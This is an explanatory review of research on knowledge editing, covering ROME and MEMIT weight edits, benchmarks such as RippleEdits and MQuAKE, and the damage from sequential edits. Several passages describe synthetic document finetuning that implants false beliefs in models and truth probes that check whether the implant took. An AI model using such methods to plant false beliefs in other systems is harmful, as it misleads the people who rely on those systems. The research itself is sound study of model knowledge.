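# Does rewriting training data piece by piece leave language models with contradictory knowledge?

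## What it means to rewrite training data piece by piece

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents, its corpus. Developers who want to change what a model treats as true, or which values its answers express, can alter the numbers inside the model, train it further on new documents, or change the corpus before training starts. Most of these changes concern one fact, one attribute or one document at a time, but a change to one claim has consequences for others. Researchers have therefore tested whether such changes carry over to related claims or leave the model with the new claim alongside old ones that contradict it.

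Suppose a developer edits part of a web corpus to place the Louvre in Rome. The developer changes the encyclopedia entry and a few hundred news stories but leaves every other document alone. Museum guides still send visitors to the right bank of the Seine, train timetables still list a Louvre station on lines 1 and 7 of the Paris Métro, and biographies of curators still say they moved to Paris to take up their posts. These documents imply that the Louvre is in Paris even if they never state it.

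| Question | Before the change | After a coherent change |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Italy |
| Which river runs past it? | The Seine | Not the Seine |
| Does a list of museums in Paris include it? | Yes | No |
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Paris |
| Who painted the *Mona Lisa*? | Leonardo da Vinci | Leonardo da Vinci |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu | Honolulu |
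| Why does a Paris Métro station bear the museum's name? | The museum is next to it | No settled answer |

The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other facts that must change, appear or disappear for the edited fact to fit the rest of the model's knowledge. A change propagates when it spreads from the trained claim to the claims that follow from it.

The Métro station is a harder case because "The Louvre is in Rome" could mean that the museum moved there or that it was always there. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. Their example is a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street and could live almost anywhere. A test of propagation needs questions with known answers, so it can cover only part of what an edit implies.

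### How a model acquires a fact

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a passage and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. Training compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard objective, which for a single passage is to minimise

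L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ),

where xᵢ is the i-th token and θ stands for the weights. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70 after "The Louvre is in", a document that continues with "Paris" adds −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, to the loss. If the model gives "Rome" 0.01, an altered document adds about 4.61, and the resulting adjustment pushes "Rome" up.

The model learns the museum's location because it helps to predict text, not because anyone enters it as a fact. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) therefore defines a model's knowledge as its capability to produce factual outputs. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that it kept learning and forgetting facts throughout. How often a fact appeared in the corpus could not alone explain this pattern.

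Every term in the sum concerns one token in one passage, so no step in this procedure compares facts with one another. For example, the step that raises the probability of "Rome" after "The Louvre is in" contains no term for the river or the Métro. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal as positive and local, because it rewards the continuations that occur in the text and leaves the relations between predictions implicit, such as that a sentence and its negation should not both hold.

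The training objective does not reward settling on one city. If a quarter of the passages that continue the phrase give Rome and the rest give Paris, the model minimises its loss by assigning Rome a probability of 0.25 and Paris 0.75. If the Rome passages also share a recognisable style, the model can lower its loss further by predicting Rome in that style and Paris elsewhere.

Facts in a model are not all isolated from one another. Different contexts use the same weights, so adjusting them for one sentence affects others, and Hase and colleagues point to evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that help to predict later data. They still doubt that a few extra steps of next-token prediction amount to revising knowledge. The training data are static, and nothing in training requires a model to work out what else must change when it learns a new fact.

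Pretraining is a model's long first training on a large corpus. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, partly through human judgments of its answers. Finetuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of texts.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often finetune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the finetuned model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. If d and k are both 4,096, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 1 has 8,192. Even a correction this small can have broad effects, because it applies to every input, including those unrelated to the Louvre.

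### Four ways to make the change

A knowledge edit deliberately changes one fact in a model's output, either by altering the model's weights directly or by training it further. In a weight edit, a researcher computes a change to selected weights so that the model completes a given prompt differently. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, 2022) does this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A weight edit does not involve the corpus, which makes it the most local of the four methods.

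Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is further training on many model-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write documents such as news articles and textbook passages about a world in which the claim was true, then revised the drafts. They finetuned with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The SDF models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) were each trained on 10,000 documents, in a single pass.

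Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training examples with one attribute changed. For example, it might copy a sentence about a surgeon and her patients and change "her" to "his". Corpus rewriting uses a language model to rephrase or alter documents before another model trains on them. The developer may only want cleaner prose, in which case any change to the facts is accidental.

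### What counts as a contradiction

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes models as having a collection of belief-like behavioural tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. Researchers have no list of beliefs to check for conflicts, so whether a model contradicts itself depends on which behaviour they measure. Three kinds of measurement recur.

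The simplest test is to ask the same thing in different words. An edited model might complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome" and still include the Louvre when asked for the sights of Paris. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, documents this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after an edit to its weights that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model associated the tower with Rome when prompts named the tower, but it still brought up the tower in response to a prompt that started from Paris.

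A model's answers can also be logically inconsistent as a set. For example, a model might affirm "The Louvre is in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy" but deny "The Louvre is in Italy". Richardson and colleagues tested twelve pretrained models, none of them edited, on logical constraints like this. One constraint required exactly one of two claims to hold, such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France". The models did better than a chance baseline on only 9% to 32% of such examples, and on 16% to 23% of those that paired a claim with its negation. A model can fail by supporting both claims or neither, so the low scores do not show that these models usually support both. The test also converts next-token probabilities into judgments of whether a continuation is acceptable, though the pattern held across the conversion settings the researchers tried.

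Probabilities that do not fit together are a subtler failure, because each may look reasonable alone. For any claim A,

P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

A model is logically coherent if the probabilities it gives to related claims follow certain rules. One rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. If a model gives 0.90 to "The Louvre is in Rome" and, in a separate conversation, 0.25 to "The Louvre is not in Rome", the two sum to 1.15 and break the rule by 0.15. Another rule is that a claim can never be less probable than a narrower claim that implies it, so "The Louvre is in Italy" must be at least as probable as "The Louvre is in Rome".

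*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures such gaps by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. In one especially incoherent case, a model forecasting a stock's return assigned a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the adjoining range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. At prices equal to these probabilities, someone who bought a third of a unit of each separate bet and sold a third of a unit of the combined bet would gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did. Economists and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The profit can be calculated without knowing the outcome, so the measure is useful for claims whose truth nobody has settled.

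Probabilistic coherence, a more demanding standard, is how closely a model's probabilities match those that a Bayesian reasoner, who updates by the rules of probability, would hold given the same evidence. Evidence that the Louvre is in Rome should make it more likely, but not certain, that its guards speak Italian, and logic alone does not determine how much more likely.

### Calibration and truth probes

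Coherent answers can still be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are true. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, note that a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent. It would also be calibrated on a set of statements half of which are true, but its answers wouldn't help the user tell the true statements from the false ones. In practice, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar compared, rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91, but the guaranteed betting profit varied about a hundredfold while forecast error hardly varied.

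A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues warn that an edit may change one of these without changing the other. They add that post-training on human feedback has made raw probabilities less calibrated on some benchmarks, so comparing a pretrained model with its assistant version can fail to separate the effect of an edit from that of post-training.

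A truth probe looks past the answers at the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while it processes a sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build one in the usual way. They feed a model statements of known truth, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the last token in a chosen layer. They subtract the average to get a vector h, then fit a second vector w so that

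P(true) = σ(w · h)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted w can then classify statements that played no part in the fitting. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe of this type that reached 94% accuracy on unseen statements with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

Slocum and colleagues fitted probes on general knowledge to classify claims as true or false, then applied them to the implanted claim and the original one. They counted an edit as successful only when the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original as false. In the Louvre case, the probe must classify the claim that the museum is in Rome as true and the claim that it is in Paris as false.

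A probe can classify simple statements accurately without detecting truth. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain affirmative sentences, those from some early layers ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with true ones below false ones. These probes had picked up something closer to the form of the sentence. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so a probe result means little unless we know which layer the probe came from and which types of sentence it was tested on.

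### No spread, correct spread and damage

An edit can have three outcomes, and the same edited model may show all three on different questions. In the first, the change does not spread to related facts. For example, the model answers "Rome" when asked where the Louvre is, but then directs a visitor to the Paris Métro. This often happened in earlier tests of whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it.

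A change to a fact spreads correctly when the answers in its ripple effect change and all others stay the same. Often an answer should only become more or less likely. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained on the discovery of a new planet in 2025, which might then assign a higher probability to new editions of astronomy textbooks in 2026. Treating the new editions as certain would be too large a change.

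Unwanted damage is a change to something that the edit should not affect. The Louvre example comes from a real case. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reports that after a ROME edit placed the Louvre in Rome, GPT-2-medium also linked Barack Obama with Rome. The existing benchmark had rated ROME's edits as precise, but scores fell sharply when the researchers put the edited claim, such as "The Louvre is in Rome", before each test question. A simple count of changed answers may not distinguish damage from correct spread, because both change answers other than the edited one. Telling them apart requires judging which answers should change.

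Unedited models also contradict themselves, so a contradiction found after an edit is not by itself evidence against the edit. Imel and Qi asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its complement. Over 2,304 cases from a simulated discussion, the two summed to 1.18 on average rather than 1. In a controlled test on three models, the mismatch was two to ten times larger than the change caused by a paraphrase, so loose wording does not explain it. Hase and colleagues also found incoherence in their model before they edited it. If a model's paired answers summed to 1.18 before an edit and 1.20 afterwards, the edit would account for 0.02 of the excess and the original training for the rest. The comparison also has to use identical prompts, because Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a question could raise incoherence tenfold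 with no change to the model.

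## Editing single facts in the weights and testing their consequences

Researchers can check a weight edit for contradictions by asking the edited model about related facts. They write each fact as a triplet (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object. "The Louvre is in Paris" becomes (Louvre, location, Paris), and the edit replaces the object with Rome. Triplets make it easy to generate test questions, because the object of one can be the subject of another. A program can combine (Louvre, location, Rome) with (Rome, country, Italy) to derive that the edited model should place the Louvre in Italy.

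### How ROME changes a fact

Each layer of a model like GPT-2 has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, first looked for the modules that matter most when a model completes a factual sentence. They had GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion weights, complete 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a different activation to its original value in each run. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Around this position, the feed-forward modules contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only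 1.6.

ROME treats one matrix W in a middle feed-forward module as a memory. A vector k, the key, encodes the subject, and the product Wk, the value, encodes what the model can state about it. To get the Louvre's key, the researchers run the model on the museum's name after 50 short random openings and average the activations. They then search for a value v that makes the model complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Louvre is a", so that the Louvre remains a museum. Finally, they replace W with

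W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C records how keys overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the Louvre's key now retrieves the new value. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ disturbs the other stored pairs least, as measured by squared error. The added term is a column of numbers times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix like the smallest LoRA correction, but a formula produces it in one step.

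The same formula determines what happens to every other subject. If q is another subject's key, its value shifts in the same direction as the Louvre's, scaled by

(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Suppose each key has only two numbers, C is the identity matrix, the Louvre's key is (1, 0) and the Musée d'Orsay's is (0.6, 0.8). The factor is then 0.6, so the Orsay receives 60% of the change although that museum has not moved. A subject with the key (0, 1) receives none, even if the edit has consequences for it. How far the edit spreads within this layer depends on how much the keys overlap, and the formula does not represent whether one fact follows from another.

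ROME also edits facts in only one direction, because it stores the new fact under the subject's key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. The earlier Eiffel Tower edit showed the same one-way effect.

Two other methods appear in most of the tests below. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. MEND uses a small additional network, trained beforehand, to convert an ordinary finetuning step on the new fact into a more targeted change to the weights.

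ROME did very well on the tests then in use. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, and edited 2,000 of them, one at a time, into GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They tested each edit with prompts about the edited fact and about similar subjects, but not about the edit's consequences. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, such as other museums in Paris, it favoured that object 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing.

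### Testing what follows from an edit

In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether correcting one claim also corrects the claims it implies. They used models with about 100 million weights that labelled claims true or false. For example, after correcting a model's label for "A viper is a vertebrate", they checked its label for "A viper has a brain". Accuracy on the implied claims rose from 58.3% to 75.5% after corrections with SLAG, their method for training an editing network. Ordinary gradient descent on the corrected claim reached 72.5%, so some consequences followed without a special method.

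The same researchers also changed each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other labels flipped. They found 1.88 million such links, about 180 per claim, and saw no clear reason why some claims were linked and others weren't. One part of the graph includes claims about Middle-earth, the Chrysler Building and the film *Despicable Me 2*. When changing claim A flipped B, and changing B flipped C, changing A flipped C only 67% of the time. The models were also inconsistent before any edit. A model that denied an implied claim, such as that vipers have brains, should also have denied the claim that implied it, but did so only 16.5% of the time.

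Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) developed a broader benchmark, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. In their main example, they give the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and apply six tests.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
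| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

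The questions are at most two steps from the edited fact, and Wikidata, a public database of facts, can supply the answers. This partly avoids the objection that many consequences of an edit are undefined.

The paper's abstract lists 5,000 edits in the benchmark, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts that a model may not have seen in training, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen entities and 1,000 false edits to popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average.

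Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new fact when asked directly, and they kept only questions that relied on facts the model already knew. For example, if an edit gave Prince a new mother, the model had to know who her children were before they asked it about his new siblings. These filters stop a failed edit or a gap in the model's knowledge from counting as a failure to propagate, but they left only about 800 of the 2,000 recent edits and a third of their questions for GPT-J.

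Weight edits scored poorly even on the questions that remained after filtering. Averages over the six tests ranged from 38% to 66% across models and methods. Scores on subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%, so the averages overstate how well a change spread to different facts. In logical generalisation, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. Popular subjects in their data had 115 Wikidata facts on average, and random ones had 13. The filter kept about three quarters of the questions for popular entities and a third for random ones, so the two sets differed in more than popularity.

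Scores for facts that should have stayed the same were also low. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, relation specificity averaged 37.6% over the three subsets. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, so a single edit made it get more than 60% of them wrong on average. In the Prince example, this would mean that adding a brother makes the model wrong about who Prince's mother is. A benchmark that tested only whether the change spread to related facts would have missed this damage.

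Even some of the correct answers may not be evidence of propagation, since a model can answer some questions by repeating the object it has just learned. In the test set that *PropMEND* (2025) took from the benchmark, 31.9% of the propagation questions had an answer that appeared word for word in the edited fact. *PropMEND* reports those questions separately.

### Stating the new fact in the prompt

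Cohen and colleagues compared the weight edits with in-context editing, which states the new fact before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. A prompt might begin "Imagine that the Louvre was in Rome" and then ask which country the museum is in. Averaged over the subsets, in-context editing scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion. These models could therefore work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so poor reasoning cannot fully explain ROME's weaker results.

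Stating the fact did not lead to high scores on the logical tests. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, averaged 77.7% on the popular subset but only 31.0% on logical generalisation. It declined to answer 49% of a sample of 100 logical questions, compared with 28% for LLaMA. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest ripple category and uses logical rules to guide edits towards the facts that follow from them.

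The error analysis in RippleEdits is its most useful part for the question of contradictory knowledge. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures by hand for each of six combinations of model and editing method. In 10% to 32% of them, the model gave its old answer, as it would if it placed the Louvre in Rome but still put it beside the Seine. After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% of failures were the old answer, 45% were replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and 34.5% were wrong objects or unrelated text. More often than leaving the old consequence in place, the edit removed it without producing the right one.

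### Chains of facts

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of consequences with questions that require two to four facts in sequence. One question is which city houses the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The correct answer is then Beijing, which requires combining both edits with the unedited fact that the university employed Watt.

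The test used 3,000 chains of facts, chosen from those for which GPT-J could recall every original fact. Before editing, the model answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions, counting a chain as correct if it answered any of three wordings. After ROME edits, it could recall every separate fact in the updated chain 84.6% of the time, but its score on the multi-step questions fell to 7.4%. After MEMIT edits, recall was higher, at 91.3%, but the multi-step score was 7.0%. The model could therefore recall most of the edited facts when asked directly, but it usually did not use them to answer questions that depended on them.

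Asking GPT-J to write out intermediate steps raised its score after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%. A second set of questions used real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as new heads of government. On these, writing out the steps raised accuracy with MEND from 16.0% to 38.2%, while ROME reached only 11.3%. The unedited model scored 46.8% on the old facts. Writing out the steps turns one difficult question into several direct ones, which the edited models already answered well.

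Zhong and colleagues built on this with MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate list. The model breaks the question into parts, drafts an answer to each, looks up the most relevant edit and revises the draft if the two conflict. With MeLLo, GPT-J's accuracy was 38.9% on the false edits and 85.9% on the real changes. Accuracy on the false edits fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 chains, partly because the model then had to find the relevant edits among them. Editing the weights also worked less well when there were many edits, which raises the separate problem of cumulative damage.

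*RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead puts worked examples in the prompt. Each contains a new fact, a question, the reasoning that connects them and an answer. On the false edits in MQuAKE, Vicuna-7B, an open model built on LLaMA, scored 87.3% with five such examples. It scored 20.6% when the prompt only stated the new fact, and 20.0% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. The default examples came from MQuAKE, and the method picked those closest to the question, so part of the gain may come from showing the model the test's question patterns. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with the examples, slightly below the 50.2% it reached after MEMIT edits.

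These prompting methods show what a model can infer from a fact it is given. They don't make the model's stored knowledge consistent, and their effect ends when the new fact is no longer in the prompt.

### Why some facts move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to make an answer more probable. If two facts have similar gradients, an adjustment that raises one should raise the other. For facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, they define gradient similarity as

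GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For a very small training step along the first gradient, calculus guarantees that the probability of the second answer rises if the cosine is positive and falls if it is negative. ROME and MEMIT edits are larger and follow a different procedure, so whether the measure works for them has to be tested.

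Qin and colleagues measured gradient similarity in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, using two editing methods and questions from RippleEdits. It correlated with success on related facts, with a correlation as high as 0.85 in one setting. They did not manipulate gradient similarity to see whether propagation changed, so the result does not show that it causes edits to propagate.

If this account is right, editing one fact can also push a model towards claims that are logically unrelated to it, or that even contradict it. After Qin and colleagues edited both models to say that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across their examples, the probability of the edited object rose almost in step in the original sentence and its negation, and the two sentences had very similar gradients.

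The edited object can also appear in answers where it doesn't belong. Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and gradient similarity was again higher for the wrong answer. In Baichuan, which was trained on Chinese and English, an edit made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other, and the gradient similarities between the two versions of a fact were close to zero. The paper's abstract links all three problems to low similarity, but the negation problem occurred with high similarity. Similarity helps predict whether two answers will change together, including when they should not.

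Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in probability on the two RippleEdits tests in which facts should stay the same. They conclude that the measure applies specifically to facts that ought to change, but the result counts against the explanation that shared gradients cause edits to spread. A model's gradients contain no label for which facts ought to change, so if shared gradients caused the spread, they should help predict the unwanted changes too.

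Other evidence does connect unwanted changes to similarity inside the model. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared facts by their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in a model. Edits tended to disturb facts whose embeddings were similar to the edited fact's, even when the facts were not linked in a database. The best existing editing method they tested still severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) accordingly treats editing as a joint problem of coordinating the facts that should change and keeping the edit from affecting those that should not.

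### Newer benchmarks and newer models

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to generate consequences automatically in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They used a program to find rules in a database of facts and had a language model write questions from those rules. On one set of edits, finetuned GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer on the edited facts and 0.5 on the implied ones, the largest gap they report. ROME on GPT-2 Medium scored 16.4 on the edited facts and 8.7 on the implied ones.

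These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. One of the rules is that spouses share a nationality, so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should also change her husband's. But couples can differ in nationality, so a model that leaves the husband British has not contradicted itself. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored only 1.3 on the edited facts but 14.3 on the implied ones. The more likely explanation is that the model could answer many of the implied questions without the edit, though Moteu Ngoli and colleagues read the result as promising generalisation. Their published samples include "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?", and Meng and colleagues had already found that Knowledge Neurons barely installs new facts in GPT-2 XL. The benchmark covers only GPT-2 models, so it cannot show whether newer ones do better.

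Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, provide better evidence on that point with TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 problems split equally among question answering, coding and mathematics. For each problem, they asked the model ten times about each fact it needed and counted a fact as unknown if the most common answer was wrong. They then supplied the unknown facts in the prompt or finetuned the model on them, rather than using ROME or similar weight edits. Most of the unknown facts in question answering were real changes, such as a new prime minister, and those in coding included current replacements for outdated commands.

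The table shows the percentage of problems the model answered correctly with reasoning that included every required fact. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini share a row because Feng and colleagues treat o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, as the longer-thinking version of GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model and task | No new facts | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the prompt, longer thinking | Finetuned on the facts |
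|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B, questions | 12.5 | 13.1 | – | 12.7 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, questions | 4.5 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B, questions | 10.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B, coding | 27.2 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, mathematics | 68.8 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini / o4-mini, questions | 22.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini / o4-mini, coding | 35.9 | 36.8 | 40.6 | – |
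| GPT-4.1-mini / o4-mini, mathematics | 79.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | – |

Newer models can close much of the gap in question answering when the facts are in the prompt. Finetuning on the same facts, which is closer to what a developer does when changing training data, made almost no difference to any model in the table. The finetuned models also rarely included the required facts in their reasoning. Qwen-3 8B did so on 10.5% of questions before finetuning and 10.3% after. The problem therefore arose before any multi-step inference, because this finetuning did not make the new facts available to the model. A different training procedure might do so, so the result doesn't rule out propagation from finetuning in general.

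Longer thinking had mixed effects. In question answering, it helped o4-mini but reduced Qwen-3 1.7B's share of correct answers from 90.9% to 51.2%. In mathematics, it raised Qwen's share of correct answers from 57.6% to 75.6% but lowered its score on the stricter measure from 49.2% to 7.1%. Qwen often solved the problems without using all the steps that Feng and colleagues had supplied, so it failed to use the given facts but did not necessarily fail at the mathematics.

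The amount of supplied information also mattered. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen-3 1.7B's question-answering score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%.

In coding, even the strongest model gained little. With longer thinking, o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0% of the problems, but it both used them and produced a working program in only 40.6%. Many of its failures were therefore ordinary programming errors, which are weak evidence about conflicts between old and new knowledge. Both OpenAI models date from April 2025, and models have since improved so much at coding that current ones would probably make fewer of these errors. TRACK did not finetune either OpenAI model, so its results don't show whether a stronger model would also make better use of facts added to its weights.

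## Making many edits in a row and testing general ability

Many tests of weight edits change one fact, question the model and restore the original weights before the next edit. But a developer who used edits to update a model over time would need to keep them all. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small unwanted changes can build up even if every edit succeeds on its own.

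In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how repeated editing affects abilities unrelated to the edited facts. They inserted false facts from CounterFact, one at a time, into Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion weights each. They then gave the models four standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. PMET is an editing method similar to MEMIT.

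| Model and edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, unedited | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| 20 ROME edits | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| 50 ROME edits | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| 100 ROME edits | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 MEMIT edits | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| 500 MEMIT edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 PMET edits | 45.7 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 62.3 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
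| 50 ROME edits | 38.6 | 16.7 | 38.4 | 41.9 |
| 20 PMET edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first 20 ROME edits did little harm to Llama2-7B. After 50, its MMLU score was close to the 25% that guessing would give, and after 100 it was almost zero. A score that far below guessing means the model had stopped producing usable answers. When Li and colleagues continued to 10,000 edits, models responded to every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

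The answers to one maths problem show an intermediate stage. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama2-7B correctly added 60, 180 and 126 to get 366, and still did so after ten ROME edits. After 50 ROME edits, it multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9. After 50 MEMIT edits, it calculated the 126 correctly but left out the first month and answered 306. These errors don't follow from any false claim about a museum's location or a person's employer.

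Li and colleagues conclude that editing affects all abilities about equally, but their table suggests that maths can decline first. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B had lost about 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score. A maths solution needs several correct steps in a row, so a small rise in errors per step could explain the larger drop.

Llama2-7B also kept its scores through 1,000 edits with MEND. These tests measured general ability, not whether the edits had worked, so a steady score could mean that the edits barely changed the model. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that MEND severely damaged the same model after 10 edits from a different dataset. The two papers also disagree about model size, with larger models deteriorating more slowly under ROME in the first but losing more ability in the second.

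Anand (2026) measured both edit success and general ability in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*. In three of five combinations of model and editing method, 1,000 edits reduced MMLU scores to the level of guessing. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and the usual check on similar facts showed nothing alarming.

### How small updates add up

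ROME and MEMIT add a matrix to the weights with each edit. After n edits, a matrix in an edited layer has become

Wₙ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

Each edit also shifts an unrelated subject's value in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Suppose every edit changes its own subject's value by a vector of length 1 and every overlap is 0.05. A single edit then shifts the unrelated value by 0.05. If the changes point in independent directions, the total shift after n edits is typically about 0.05√n, which is 0.5 after 100 edits and 1.6 after 1,000. If they all point the same way, the total shift is 5 after 100 edits.

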